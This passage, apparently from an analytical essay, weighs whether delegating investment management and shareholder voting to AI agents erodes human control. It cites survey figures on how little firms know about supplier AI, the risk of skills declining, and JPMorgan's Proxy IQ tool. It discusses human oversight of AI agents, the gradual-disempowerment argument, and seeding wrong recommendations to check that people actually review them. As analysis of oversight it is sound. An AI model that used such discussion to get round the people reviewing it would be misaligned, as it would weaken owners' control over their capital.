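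Aghion and Tirole gave another reason for bosses to limit their supervision, because subordinates make less effort when they expect to be overruled. Software doesn't get discouraged, so checking an AI agent closely should have fewer drawbacks than checking a human manager just as closely. This is a point in favour of human control that the disempowerment argument tends to leave out.

The surveys suggest that firms often know too little about the AI they buy to have real authority over it. In the 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms knew these outside systems in depth, according to 凤凰网. For the most important ones, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts, Legal 500 reports. In 2024, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% claimed to understand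 it fully. These answers cover every kind of AI, including fraud checks and customer service, so the figures for investment systems could be better or worse. Firms may also have trouble leaving a supplier. They described many of their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested a plan for leaving, according to Lewis Silkin.

A second AI could keep the owner informed, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests for people who want truthful advice about their own interests. In the model, this raises E at little cost to her. It works best if the adviser is independent of the agent. But in the 2026 survey, the three largest suppliers accounted for 54% of the arrangements through which firms get access to models, so the adviser and the agent could easily share blind spots. She would also be giving the adviser real authority over what she believes.

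### Loss of skill

Owners who dismiss an agent need somebody who can do its job. *The Perils of Declining Judgment in the Age of AI* (2026), an opinion essay on the blog of CFA Institute, a professional body for investors, argues that heavy reliance on AI erodes people's ability to do such work. It cites research in which people did better with AI but lost the gains once they could no longer use it, and a study of companies that hired fewer junior staff after adopting AI.

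Sisodia cites a study of customer support in which an AI assistant helped beginners much more than experienced staff. Sisodia also cites a Stanford analysis of payroll data, which showed a 13% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Beginners may thus work better with AI while fewer of them get a job in which to learn. Sisodia adds that those who do get one may produce better work without becoming more able to do it unaided. Neither finding comes from investment firms, and neither study measured whether portfolio managers had become worse at choosing investments. The danger that people will fail to develop or keep their skills is plausible, but there is little evidence that this has happened in investing.

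If delegation costs people control of capital because too few of them learn to manage it, the loss will show up late. Suppose an industry hires ten people a year, each needs ten years to become a good portfolio manager, and each then works for another 30. It has 300 experienced managers. If it halves its hiring today, it still has 300 after ten years and 250 after 20. If it then notices the problem and goes back to hiring ten a year, the number still falls to 200 over the next decade, because it hired only five people a year in the previous one. Being able to respond later is therefore much less reassuring for skills, which take years to rebuild, than for contracts. However, higher pay could bring some managers out of retirement, and AI might shorten the training.

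An individual saver can end the delegation more easily, by dismissing the agent and buying an index fund, which takes almost no skill. But if machines do most of the trading that sets market values, the fund's holdings will still depend on those trades. The saver would regain little influence, except possibly through the votes that come with the shares.

### Voting at company meetings

Shareholders vote on who sits on a company's board, how it pays its executives and whether it merges with another company. Large fund managers cast these votes for their clients at thousands of meetings, and many have paid two proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, for research and recommendations.

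In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management division said in an internal memo that it would stop using proxy advisers in the United States, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). The division is replacing them with an AI tool called Proxy IQ. CNBC's *JPMorgan’s Asset Management Will No Longer Use Controversial Proxy Advisors* reports that the bank dropped both the advisers' data and their voting recommendations. Banking Dive reported that the changeover would end in the first quarter of the year.

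Accounts differ on how much the bank has delegated. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, wrote that the division, which manages more than $7 trillion, would rely "solely" on the AI platform. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026), in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, drew on the Wall Street Journal's report and described less delegation, with Proxy IQ analysing data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and giving recommendations to portfolio managers. This second account is more likely to be right because it specifies what the tool produces and who receives it. The arrangement it describes resembles trade-by-trade approval.

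The case does not fit well with the idea that competition forces firms to give up control. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had complained of the proxy advisers' "undue influence", and conservative politicians were attacking them for supporting environmental and social proposals. The bank was replacing outside advisers with its own tool, so its staff may well have more influence over the votes than before. The savers whose money buys the shares had little say under either arrangement.

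Votes are still harder to delegate than most trades. A fund that regrets buying a share can sell it, but it can't undo a merger it helped to approve. It is also hard to check whether a vote was right, because nobody sees how the company would have done if the vote had gone the other way. Under Sisodia's matrix, people would make such decisions and AI would only find and organise the information. JPMorgan's tool also recommends how to vote.

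Portfolio managers will often lack the time to form their own view. Suppose the 3,000 meetings have ten items each and half the meetings take place within 40 working days in spring. That makes 375 votes a day. Thirty people could handle about a dozen a day each and skim the routine ones, such as the re-election of a director nobody opposes. But if Proxy IQ also classifies items as routine, it influences the outcome before anyone reads a recommendation, much as the short list of contracts influenced the trades of DXRG's agents.

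The most useful evidence would be how often portfolio managers overrule the tool on contested votes. A low rate could mean that its recommendations are good or that nobody is reading them. To distinguish the two, the bank could insert a few plainly wrong recommendations, as Anthropic did with its coding agent.
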